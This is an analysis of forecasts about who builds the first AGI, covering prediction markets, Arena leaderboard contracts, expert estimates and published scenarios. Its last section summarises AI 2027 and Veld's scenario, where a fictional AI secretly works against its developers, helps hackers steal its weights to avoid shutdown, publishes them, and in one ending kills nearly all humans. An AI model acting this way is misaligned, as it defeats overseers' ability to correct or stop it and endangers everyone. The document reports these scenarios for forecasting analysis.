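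In November 2024, Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone* gave a 34% chance that a Chinese company will have developed it and a 32% chance that a company from the European Union will have. Together, these leave about a third for the United States and the rest of the world. Both estimates deserve little weight, because several other options in the same market stood at exactly 50%, which suggests that hardly anybody had traded on those options. One of them was the AI's use in a particular humanoid robot.

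Five months later, 43 traders gave a Chinese company only a 3% chance on Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*. The market's creator was to judge which organisation had the best models available at the time, so the market was closer to betting on AI leaderboards than to forecasting AGI.

### Expert estimates for China

Justin Lin, the technical lead for the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the clearest estimate from an insider. When asked at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years, he answered "below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic, Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) describes the outcome more narrowly, as overtaking companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic through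 fundamental breakthroughs.

Lin said this was because American companies put enormous computing power into research on next-generation models, while Chinese companies have little to spare. He knows the Chinese industry well, but as an executive short of chips, he has some reason to emphasise the shortage.

Lin's 20% and the 19% left over on Metaculus are estimates for different events, even though the numbers are close. A Chinese company could overtake OpenAI in 2028 and fall behind again before anyone built AGI. It is also possible that all the Chinese companies stay behind until 2031, when Lin's period ends, and one of them builds the first AGI in 2035.

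Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said at the same meeting that the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening". By June he sounded more optimistic. When Musk predicted that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long" (Morales, 2026, *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have*). Both of Tang's statements could be right, because Anthropic had reached that level by June and could move further ahead while a Chinese company worked to match it by December 2026.

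An older forum essay, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, gives a 70% probability that the United States is "much more likely" than China to create transformative AI first. A reader objected that the chance of the United States being first would be a clearer figure, and the author agreed. If "much more likely" means at least 80%, that chance could be anywhere from 56% (0.7 × 0.8, if the United States has no chance in the other cases) to 94% (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8, if it is certain to be first in the 70% and has an 80% chance in the other cases).

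### Bets on an announcement

Several markets resolve when somebody claims to have AGI. Kalshi's contract on companies, reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. Calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough. In June 2026 the price was 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% for one before 2031. The Metaculus median for AGI itself was December 2032 that month, but it had moved to November 2030 by October. Traders apparently think a company may claim AGI well before its system could pass Metaculus's test.

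AI companies have some reason to claim they have developed AGI, since the claim can bring publicity and investment. But they can also hold back from making it. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as no.

Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. Around December 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance of this at 11% to 15%, according to The Information. By June 2026, 504 traders had bet a total of $78,000 on the Polymarket contract, according to the market tracker Struct. The price doesn't measure OpenAI's chance of being first, because the contract would pay out even if Anthropic had announced AGI a month earlier.

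The announcement questions about countries are even less informative. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* stood at 60% in May 2026, and only three people had traded on it. The market resolves yes if *either* country announces AGI by the end of 2030 and no if neither does, so the 60% doesn't show which country is more likely to be first. It is consistent with a 55% chance that the United States announces first by then and a 5% chance that China does, or the reverse.

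*Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved in its country* (2025), a question from the research organisation RAND's Forecasting Initiative, covered declarations up to 31 July 2026. An American official's formal statement that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have counted, even if no scientist agreed. The same statement from a French official would not have counted, because the declaration had to be about the official's own country. A government's announcement that it had superintelligence would not have counted either, unless it used the term AGI. Forecasters therefore had to estimate the political appeal of making such a declaration as well as the progress of the technology.

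### Does the race have a finish line?

Some experts think "who will be first" is a poor question. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck) summarises an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania, where participants criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined because its timelines and measures keep changing and nobody has explained what winning would mean. Several speakers thought companies and investors encouraged talk of a race because it served their interests.

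Existing definitions of AGI support this complaint. In one framework by Google DeepMind researchers, an early level of AGI only has to equal or slightly surpass an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An OpenAI employee said in 2024 that the company had already achieved AGI, which the employee defined as "better than most humans at most tasks". By that definition, the first AGI was built before Metaculus opened its question.

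The United States and China may also have different goals. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, likewise thinks Americans misunderstand what drives Chinese AI companies, which he says are "born to make money" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Many participants at the Pennsylvania conference expected the real winner to be the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy and government, and thought China was ahead in this.

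Forecasters can set their own threshold for advanced AI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney rejected several definitions as too vague and chose the tenfold speed-up partly because a trial could test it. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, while others would have one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which team was which would then compare the results. If the trial never takes place, a panel of experts would decide instead.

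A company or country can reach this threshold first even if not everyone is racing towards it. For example, a Chinese company that only wanted to sell software could still be the first to build such a system. Reaching the threshold could also matter for power, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

I think this reply is enough to make "who will be first" a meaningful question, as long as forecasters say which line they mean.

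Which company or country builds AGI first may depend on how AGI is defined. Someone could reasonably expect an American company to be the first to automate AI research and China to be the first to reach 30% annual economic growth, so it makes little sense to average forecasts that use different definitions.

### Being first and being dominant

A forecast of who will build AGI first does not show how large the lead will be. Suppose five companies are equally likely to be first. The first AGI might improve so quickly that within a month no rival can catch up, in which case one company will dominate. Or all five companies might build AGI within six weeks of each other and go on competing for customers, in which case none will. A well-informed forecaster would give each company a 20% chance of being first in either case.

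Even a company that is very likely to build AGI first may not dominate. If one company were reliably three weeks ahead of its rivals, forecasters could give it a 95% chance of being first, but a three-week lead might give it very little advantage.

Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* was almost evenly split in May 2026, giving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a 14% chance each of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. The 11 traders may have expected a close race, or they may have had no idea who was ahead. The bets are also separate, so all four would pay out if all four companies made an announcement.

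The two Metaculus forecasts from June 2026 allow a rough estimate of how likely the first company to build AGI is to go on to dominate the world economy. If only that company can dominate, and there is an 87% chance that a for-profit company is first, then for the overall chance of a dominant company to be 5%, the winner must dominate in about 6% of cases (0.05 / 0.87). At that rate, Alphabet, which has a 33.1% chance of being first, has about a 1.9% chance of being first and then dominating. The corresponding chance is 1.5% for Anthropic and 1.2% for OpenAI.

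This calculation treats the three companies as equally able to exploit being first, but they may not be. Alphabet, for example, has a large existing business in which it could use an AGI. If the second company to build AGI can still overtake the first, the first company's chance of dominating is even lower than 6%. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff would replace the 6% with a much higher number. At 60%, Alphabet alone would have a 20% chance of dominating, given the same forecast of who is first.

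An American company's AGI does not automatically belong to the American government. The company might sell it to customers in many countries, or the government might take control of it. The 81% for American companies includes both cases.

CNAS argues that a state with AGI could still fail to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. AGI could strengthen a country through faster growth, new weapons or influence over what people read and believe. It could also weaken the country if its builders lost control of it or it caused political turmoil at home.

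*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it favoured a more aggressive response. Participants' views of how much time there was to act depended on what they took AGI to be.

A country that builds AGI second may not stay behind for long. CNAS recommends that the US government prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

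## Betting markets on which company has the best AI model

Betting markets settle every month on which company has the best AI model available, while it may be years before anyone knows who built AGI first. On Polymarket, Google won at the end of each month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. The month-end winner therefore changed only twice in 15 months.

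"Best" here means first on a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, and the leader is usually only slightly ahead. A price of 95% for one company means traders expect it to rank first on settlement day, though perhaps only by a small margin.

### From buying a share to settlement

Polymarket and Kalshi both use the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Researchers at UC Berkeley started Arena, according to Contrary Research. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into a score for each model.

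*AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported in mid-October 2026 that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI under 1%. Meta was at 3.5%, up from 1.5% before it released its Muse Wonder models. Google won, so Anthropic shares paid nothing and a Google share bought for 70 cents paid $1, a gain of 43% before fees.

On Kalshi, traders bet on a named model. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, the contract pays $1 if that model is first at 10 a.m. New York time on the chosen date. Polymarket checks at noon, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), so a change of leader in those two hours could produce different winners. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. Polymarket also starts with the score, but if two companies' models have exactly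 the same score, the company that comes first alphabetically wins.

Adding up Kalshi's prices for one company's models can understate the company's chance of winning. Suppose Kalshi lists two Claude models at 30 and 25 cents. Only one model can win, so if the prices are accurate, there is a 55% chance that one of these two does. But Anthropic's chance might be 70%, because an unlisted Claude model could win instead. Unlisted models often win, as in July, September and October 2026, when every contract Kalshi had listed paid nothing.

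Kalshi's *TOPAI* sets out another contract, which pays if a company is first on *any* day before a set date. It would pay for a company that led for one day in August, even if the company lost the lead by the end of the month. A tie for first doesn't count, so a company could win a monthly contract on a tie-break without meeting the terms of this one.

### Winners and prices

DeFi Rate lists the results for both platforms.

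| Month-ends | Polymarket winner | Kalshi winner |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March to June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | No listed model |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (Max) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | No listed model |
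| October 2026 | Google | No listed model |

Polymarket's contract is older than this list. On 3 January 2025, Mousterou (2025) recorded end-of-January prices of 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* gives prices from December 2025 for dates three and six months away, and Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* gives prices from late July 2026 for the end of the year.

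| Date of price | For the end of | Price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google 74% | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google 65% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic about 86%, later 95% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | December 2026 | Anthropic about 67% | Not settled |
| Late July 2026 | December 2026 | Google 12%, OpenAI 9%, xAI 3% | Not settled |
| Mid-October 2026 | October 2026 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23% | Google |

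Traders did well within a month of the check and badly over longer periods. But the two misses from December 2025 both happened because Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard on 6 February, and Anthropic won every month from then until September. A favourite at 74% should lose about one time in four, so these misses are weak evidence that the prices were unreasonable.

The 12% chance given to Google of having the best model at the end of the year now looks much too low, because Google has led since October. On 24 November, its price for the end of November was 97.25%, compared with 1.45% for Anthropic. Polymarket had not yet listed a December contract, and DeFi Rate showed no prices for Kalshi's.

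Anthropic's two prices in June, 95% for that month and 67% for December, are consistent with each other. If only two companies compete and the leader has a 10% chance each month of losing first place, the original leader will be in front 63% of the time six months later, including cases where it lost the lead and regained it. By June, the lead had changed once in ten months, which also suggested a monthly chance of about 10%.

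### How small a lead can be

Arena's scores work like the chess ratings that Kokotajlo used to compare states. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A model with a 20-point lead would win about 53% of comparisons against the lower-rated model. Most gaps at the top of the leaderboard are about this size. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026).

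| Gemini 4 Carbon compared with | Lead in points | Share of votes it should win |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, in second place | 7 | 51% |
| Meta's Muse Wonder, the best model from another company | 15 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | 24 | 53% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model | 39 | 56% |

These scores come from Arena's default list, which corrects for the style of the answers. The contracts use the uncorrected list, where the scores differ somewhat.

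A small lead can justify a very high price. Suppose the leader is 20 points ahead with a week to go. New votes may shift the gap by a few points but rarely by 20, so the main risk is that a rival releases a model that immediately takes first place. If there is a 5% chance of that, a share in the leader is worth 95 cents, even though voters prefer its answers only 53% of the time. A 200-point lead would raise that preference to 76%, but it could add at most five cents to the share's value.

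Even a 7-point lead may be fairly safe for a week. If new votes typically move the gap by about 4 points (one standard deviation), they would leave the leader ahead about 96% of the time. The leader's price therefore depends heavily on how much time is left and what rivals are about to release.

### Contracts on a Chinese model

Traders have also bet on whether a Chinese model will reach first place at any time in 2026. The price was 14% to 16% in April. By June it was 12% on Kalshi, according to Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*.

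The rules for bets on Chinese companies differ too. On Polymarket, a Chinese company needs to have the highest score at any time before the end of the year, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*. Kalshi requires a Chinese model to be ranked first alone, or tied only with other Chinese models. Arena can rank models as tied when the votes don't clearly separate them, so a Chinese model two points ahead of Google's might meet Polymarket's rule but not Kalshi's.

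Chinese models came close to the top in the summer and then fell back. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) put the best of them 14th on 8 April. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered the top ten and took first place on Arena's front-end coding list, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. However, the coding list isn't used to settle these contracts. The closest a Chinese model came in the published weekly rankings was fifth place, where IT之家 listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at the start of August.

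| Date | Best Chinese model | Place | Points behind first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 5th | 13 |
| 19 October 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16th | 37 |
| 23 November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 22nd | 39 |

The October figures come from 杨 (2026), in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, and the November figures from IT之家. The gap grew by 26 points between August and November. Google's new models added 18 of those points by raising the top score from 1,509 to 1,527. The other 8 came from Qwen3.8-Max losing points after its debut, as new models sometimes do when more votes come in, which left Kimi K3 as the best Chinese model with 1,488.

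No Chinese company had won a monthly contract by the end of October. To reach first place on the default list before the year ends, a Chinese company would need a model about 40 points better than its current best.

The 12% isn't directly comparable with the "below 20 percent" that Alibaba's Justin Lin gave for a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Lin's estimate covers a much longer period, but topping a chatbot leaderboard for one day is much easier than overtaking the American leaders.

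### Ways to influence the result

Some companies may score well because their models write in a style that voters like. In 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold type and lists. On difficult requests, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first with a version of ChatGPT. The main contracts settle on the list without the correction, so a company can still gain from long, heavily formatted answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that Polymarket also had a contract for December 2025 that used the corrected list, so the same votes could have produced a different winner in each contract.

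Companies can also test several versions of a model anonymously before releasing one. If ten versions are equally good and each score is accurate to within about 6 points either way, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, by luck alone. On 18 November, the first model's lead over the second on Arena was about the same size. If a model was first tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

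Traders could try to vote for the model they have bet on. If a model has won half of 20,000 comparisons, another 400 wins would raise its share to 51% and its score by about 7 points. But Arena hides the models' names and chooses the pairs, so a trader would have to wait for the right model to come up and then recognise it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena discards votes from users with abnormal voting patterns and filters out conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity. The votes removed are less than 4% of the total.

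### Inside information and thin trading

Employees of AI companies know when the next model is coming and may know how well it did in tests. A Google employee who was confident in July about the company's autumn models could have bet on Google to have the best model at the end of the year for 12 cents a share. Kalshi's contract on Chinese models bars the leaderboard's employees and anyone with important non-public information from trading. Illegal insider trades would make prices more accurate, though mainly about release dates, and other traders would lose money to the insiders.

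Some contracts also attract far more money than others. Traders exchanged $36.3 million on Polymarket's contract for December 2025, but $4.2 million on the one for October 2026. Kalshi's October contracts drew less than $100,000. In late July, Orrery showed that Google's end-of-year price was based on $1,400 of trading and OpenAI's on $194. Two placeholders, "Company B" and "Company D", each stood at 50 cents. By June, 195 traders had put about $25,000 into Polymarket's contract on a Chinese company. One person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price in any of these smaller markets.

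### Models missing from the leaderboard

Voters can only compare models that companies let them use. If a company kept its best model for its own research, the leaderboard would show the weaker one it sells. Metaculus forecasters expect the first AGI to run for about eight weeks before the public learns of it. Two monthly contracts could settle in that time without reflecting its existence.

Governments can also make a model unavailable. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of American export controls and brought it back on 1 July, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Its absence at the end of June may be why Kalshi's contract for that month went to a Claude model from February. Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it fell short of internal targets. Some of Anthropic's months in the lead may therefore reflect Google's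 release schedule more than the state of Google's research.

### How long companies stay in front

Google's first run in the lead lasted at least six month-ends and Anthropic's lasted eight, but no single model led for that long. Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025, and at least three different Anthropic models led during that company's run. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the top model changed at least five times and the top company changed twice.

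The leader changed in two of 14 month-to-month steps, which suggests about a 14% chance of losing first place in a given month. With so few observations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Monthly checks also miss a company that takes the lead and loses it within a few weeks. Release dates can affect the results too. Gemini 4 Argon joined the leaderboard on 30 September, the same day that Anthropic won the September contract. If Google had released it a week earlier, Anthropic's run might have been a month shorter.

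Traders and forecasters sometimes disagree about how durable a lead is. In August 2026, Kalshi had a contract on which company would lead LiveBench's coding leaderboard on 31 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by two points, and Anthropic's price was close to 60 cents, which implies a chance of about 60%. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a median of 35%, slightly less than the 36.7% it gave OpenAI. Seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI coding model was the most likely thing to change the market.

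### Why a long lead is weak evidence of dominance

Claude Opus 4.6 is only 24 points below the leader nine months after its release. A company nine months ahead of all its rivals might lead this leaderboard by no more than 24 points, and voters would still prefer a rival's answer nearly half the time. But a nine-month lead could be decisive in the fast takeoffs that Aschenbrenner and Bostrom had in mind.

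This is partly because Arena's text list ranks models on everyday chat, where a model released in February may already do most of what people ask. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored one point higher than Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, which cost more than three times as much for a typical task. The two models may seem the same to a customer who needs help with a recipe but very different to someone automating AI research.

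OpenAI had no model in the top 15 that month. All 15 places went to Google, Meta and Anthropic. But in June, Metaculus forecasters had given OpenAI a 21.6% chance of building AGI first. The forecasters may have been wrong about OpenAI, but it is more likely that chat votes are a poor guide to which company is closest to AGI.

The turnover is slight evidence against self-reinforcing leads. If having the best model already helped a company improve its next one much faster than its rivals, Anthropic should have widened its lead during its eight months in front, but Google overtook it. However, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts an ever-growing lead only once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, so this record doesn't refute that prediction.

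A contract on the size of the lead would be more informative. Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), a filing with the American regulator, describes one on the number of points between OpenAI's best model and Google's, which traders could use to bet on one company gaining a large lead. But even a 300-point lead, at which voters would prefer the leader's answers 85% of the time, would only show that people liked its chatbot much better. The company might become very rich without having power over any government.

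## Lead sizes and endings in published AI scenarios

Published scenarios describe how a lead of a few months in AI could turn into lasting power over everyone else. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. The fictional American company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and China is two months behind OpenBrain in October 2027, when a crucial decision leads to one of two endings. In one, an AI takes over and kills nearly all humans. In the other, a committee of American officials and executives controls the world's strongest AI.

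The story gives no probability for either ending, but readers can use its figures for the leads to work out how much advantage a lead of a few months would give, and compare that lead with the gaps between real companies and countries.

### How faster research widens a lead

OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own research. A "progress multiplier" measures the speedup. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has its own multiplier.

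| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 (early in the year) | – | 6 months (mid-year) |
| January 2027 | 3 | – | – |
| March 2027 | 4 | – | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | – | 2 months |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | – | – | About level |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | 200 | 150 | "Close behind" |

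If AI multiplies the pace of research by *m*, a rival 6 calendar months behind is 6 × *m* months of unaided research behind. That is nine months if *m* is 1.5 and five years if *m* is 10.

The formula assumes that the leader's multiplier was *m* for the whole six months. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals release AIs that come close to the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 3 to 10 in between. If it was 3 for two months, 4 for three months and 10 for one month, OpenBrain did 28 months' worth of research in that time (2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 10), less than half of what the formula gives with a multiplier of 10.

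A lead can also get shorter in time while representing more research. In AI 2027, China is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, which equals about nine months of research without AI help. By August 2027 China is only two months behind, but over those two months AI has gone from speeding up OpenBrain's research 10 times to speeding it up 25 times. If the speedup rose steadily, the gap equals about 35 months of research without AI help, nearly four times the mid-2026 gap.

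All these figures are for algorithms only. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. In the story, the supply of computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. Counting both algorithms and computing power, China's gap in August 2027 is about 18 months of ordinary AI progress.

### When the multiplication fails

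The rival may speed up too. If its multiplier is *r*, the research gap grows by *m* − *r* months every month. In August 2027 that is 25 − 10 = 15 months. If the two multipliers become equal, the gap stops growing.

A rival that follows the leader's exact path two months later stays two months behind on the calendar, however fast both are going. DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 in August, as OpenBrain did in June. To lengthen a calendar lead, the leader needs an advantage that the rival can't copy, such as more chips. If OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, DeepCent needs a month and ten days to match one month of OpenBrain's research, so OpenBrain's lead would grow by ten days a month.

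Discoveries may also run out. In the paper's example, ordinary researchers would reach the limits of a technology after ten years, and AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in about five weeks. Under the formula, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of research, but only ten years of research are left to do. The leader would soon have nothing more to find, and the rival could catch up.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview released in August but recorded earlier that year, Lifland said the model behind the story's dates treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress. It did not account for the easiest discoveries coming first.

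Lifland and his colleagues' newer model represents this with two numbers, *M* and *β*. Every tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^*M*, because better AIs choose better experiments. It also multiplies the accumulated research needed for the next tenfold gain by 10^*β*. If nothing else changes, each tenfold gain takes 10^(*β* − *M*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *M* is larger than *β*.

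Suppose the first step, a tenfold gain, takes 12 months and *β* is 1. If *M* is 1.2, the next two steps take 7.6 and 4.8 months. A rival six months behind the leader starts out half a step behind and is more than a whole step behind by the third step. If *M* is 0.8, the next two steps take 19 and 30 months, and a six-month lag is only a fifth of a step by the third. These values are only illustrative. *M* depends mainly on how quickly AIs get better at choosing experiments, which Lifland says hardly anyone has studied.

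Finally, the leader has to turn research into factories and weapons before it can subdue another country. According to the paper, a fully robotic economy might be able to double in less than a year. If it doubled once a year, a two-month head start would give the leader only about 12% more robots, so the leader would have to rely on better designs or on robots that multiplied much faster. If the robot economy doubled every month, the same head start would give the leader four times as many robots.

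### How stolen weights narrow a lead

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. In the scenario "AI 2027", China steals the weights of Agent-2, the model that tripled OpenBrain's pace of research, in February 2027. Spies use an insider's access to copy about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers, all in under two hours.

The theft takes less than two hours and gives China a model that it might otherwise have taken many months to develop. China still trails OpenBrain, which has a better model the next month and twice as much computing power as DeepCent.

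A second theft would be much harder. After OpenBrain closes most of its fast external connections, copying the larger Agent-3 in the same way would take more than three months. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain would do 30 months' worth of research in that time, so the stolen model would be badly outdated.

Real companies may be easier to steal from than OpenBrain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead reviewed their predictions and doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the security level in their story for mid-2026, though the companies might protect their weights better than the rest of their systems. They also noted that China did not seem to have merged its AI companies' research, which it begins to do in the story in mid-2026. Stolen weights might be less useful to China without this merging.

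### Who holds power in the two endings

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it or stop and risk giving China the lead.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's lead over China grows to three months, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. The successor wins the trust of the American government and armed forces. China's AI is also misaligned, and in 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single jointly designed AI. People expect it to serve both countries, but it serves the old AIs' goals. The United States stays ahead of China throughout, but in 2030 the new AI kills nearly everyone.

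In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which appears in full in the PDF edition, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead as a result. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share, and it slowly pulls ahead again.

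The two countries' AIs then negotiate. The American AI is loyal to its owners, but the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in exchange for a minority share of the resources in space. The American side gets the rest. By about 2030, a coup has toppled the Chinese Communist Party, and countries are joining a world government that is nominally run by the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States.

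It is less clear who controls the United States. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, and the most powerful AI obeys them. The scenario describes two futures as plausible. The committee might hand its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or it might seize power permanently. The scenario predicts that the members will have fought this out among themselves by 2028, before the public understands what is at stake.

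Both endings are therefore unipolar. Suppose a reader thought these were the only two possible futures, gave the race ending a 60% chance, and expected the committee to keep its power in half of the slowdown futures. That reader would give a 60% chance to dominance by an AI and 40% to dominance by the United States, including 20% to dominance by a small group of people. The total chance of dominance by somebody would be 100%.

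AI 2027 has two unipolar endings but does not rule out other outcomes. When the interviewer asked Lifland how likely it was that one AI would run the world instead of many, he said he had no strong view. He expected much stronger global governance than today's, since some future technologies may be too dangerous to leave unregulated. He also said the joint AI, which follows the goals of two earlier ones, might behave much as two cooperating AIs would.

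### The objection that the real race is closer

Real AI companies seem closer in capability than OpenBrain and its rivals in AI 2027, and people and ideas move between them. The scenario includes some of this exchange. OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

In AI 2027, two developments limit how much rivals gain from OpenBrain's ideas and staff. The government makes OpenBrain's staff get security clearances and later wiretaps them, so fewer ideas leak. Then AIs take over the research, and computing power matters more than talented people. By December 2027, a rival could no longer make up for a shortage of chips by hiring a brilliant employee from OpenBrain.

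The second reply works only if the leader has far more chips than its rivals. Lifland conceded in the AXRP interview that the story got this wrong about American companies. When he and Kokotajlo began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mainly because it had started using large amounts of computing power earlier than the others. Computing power then turned out not to be very concentrated. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and says the authors could probably have foreseen it. By the time they noticed the gap between the companies narrowing, changing the story would have meant rewriting most of it.

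Lifland still thinks one company might win a close race. If the takeoff is fast, a company two months ahead has much better AI than its rivals. It can then earn more from each chip, so it might be able to buy their chips. If its AI earns $3 an hour on a chip and a rival's earns $1, both companies gain from a sale at any price in between. The government might also pick a favourite and use only that company's AI, which could be enough to crush competitors whose AI was nearly as good. But he thinks three companies at a similar level would make a dangerous concentration of power much less likely.

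### A scenario with three American companies

Steven Veld describes a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and DeepCent is more than six months behind.

OpenBrain finishes the first superhuman AI researcher but doesn't win. Its AI, again called Agent-4, expects to be shut down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers copy it. By early November China is ahead of the United States for the first time. Meanwhile NeuroMorph has merged into Elaris, whose AI looks more trustworthy than OpenBrain's. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 and then has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris.

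OpenBrain is the first company to build such an AI, but it does not end up dominant. One theft also puts China ahead, although the lead over it had been longer than the two months in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 then publishes its own weights, so any government with enough chips can run it.

According to a reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the story ends with another jointly designed AI enforcing a treaty that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese AI to 50%, and leaves the rest to humans.

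### Scenarios without odds

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published five scenarios with ten endings but does not estimate their probabilities. In one passage, a European country's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese front-runners within a year. *AI 2027* is much more pessimistic about Europe. In its slowdown ending, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but Europe's AI isn't good enough.

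| Scenario | Lead | Who holds power at the end | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain 3–9 months ahead of American rivals, and 2 and later 3 months ahead of China | One AI with the goals of two misaligned AIs | None |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain loses its lead over China and regains it | The United States, under a small committee or its democratic institutions | None |
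| Veld's scenario | OpenBrain 1 month ahead of two American rivals and over 6 months ahead of China | Two AIs and humans, under a treaty that a third AI enforces | No figure |
| CFG's scenarios | In one passage, a European company almost level with the leaders | Varies across ten endings | None |

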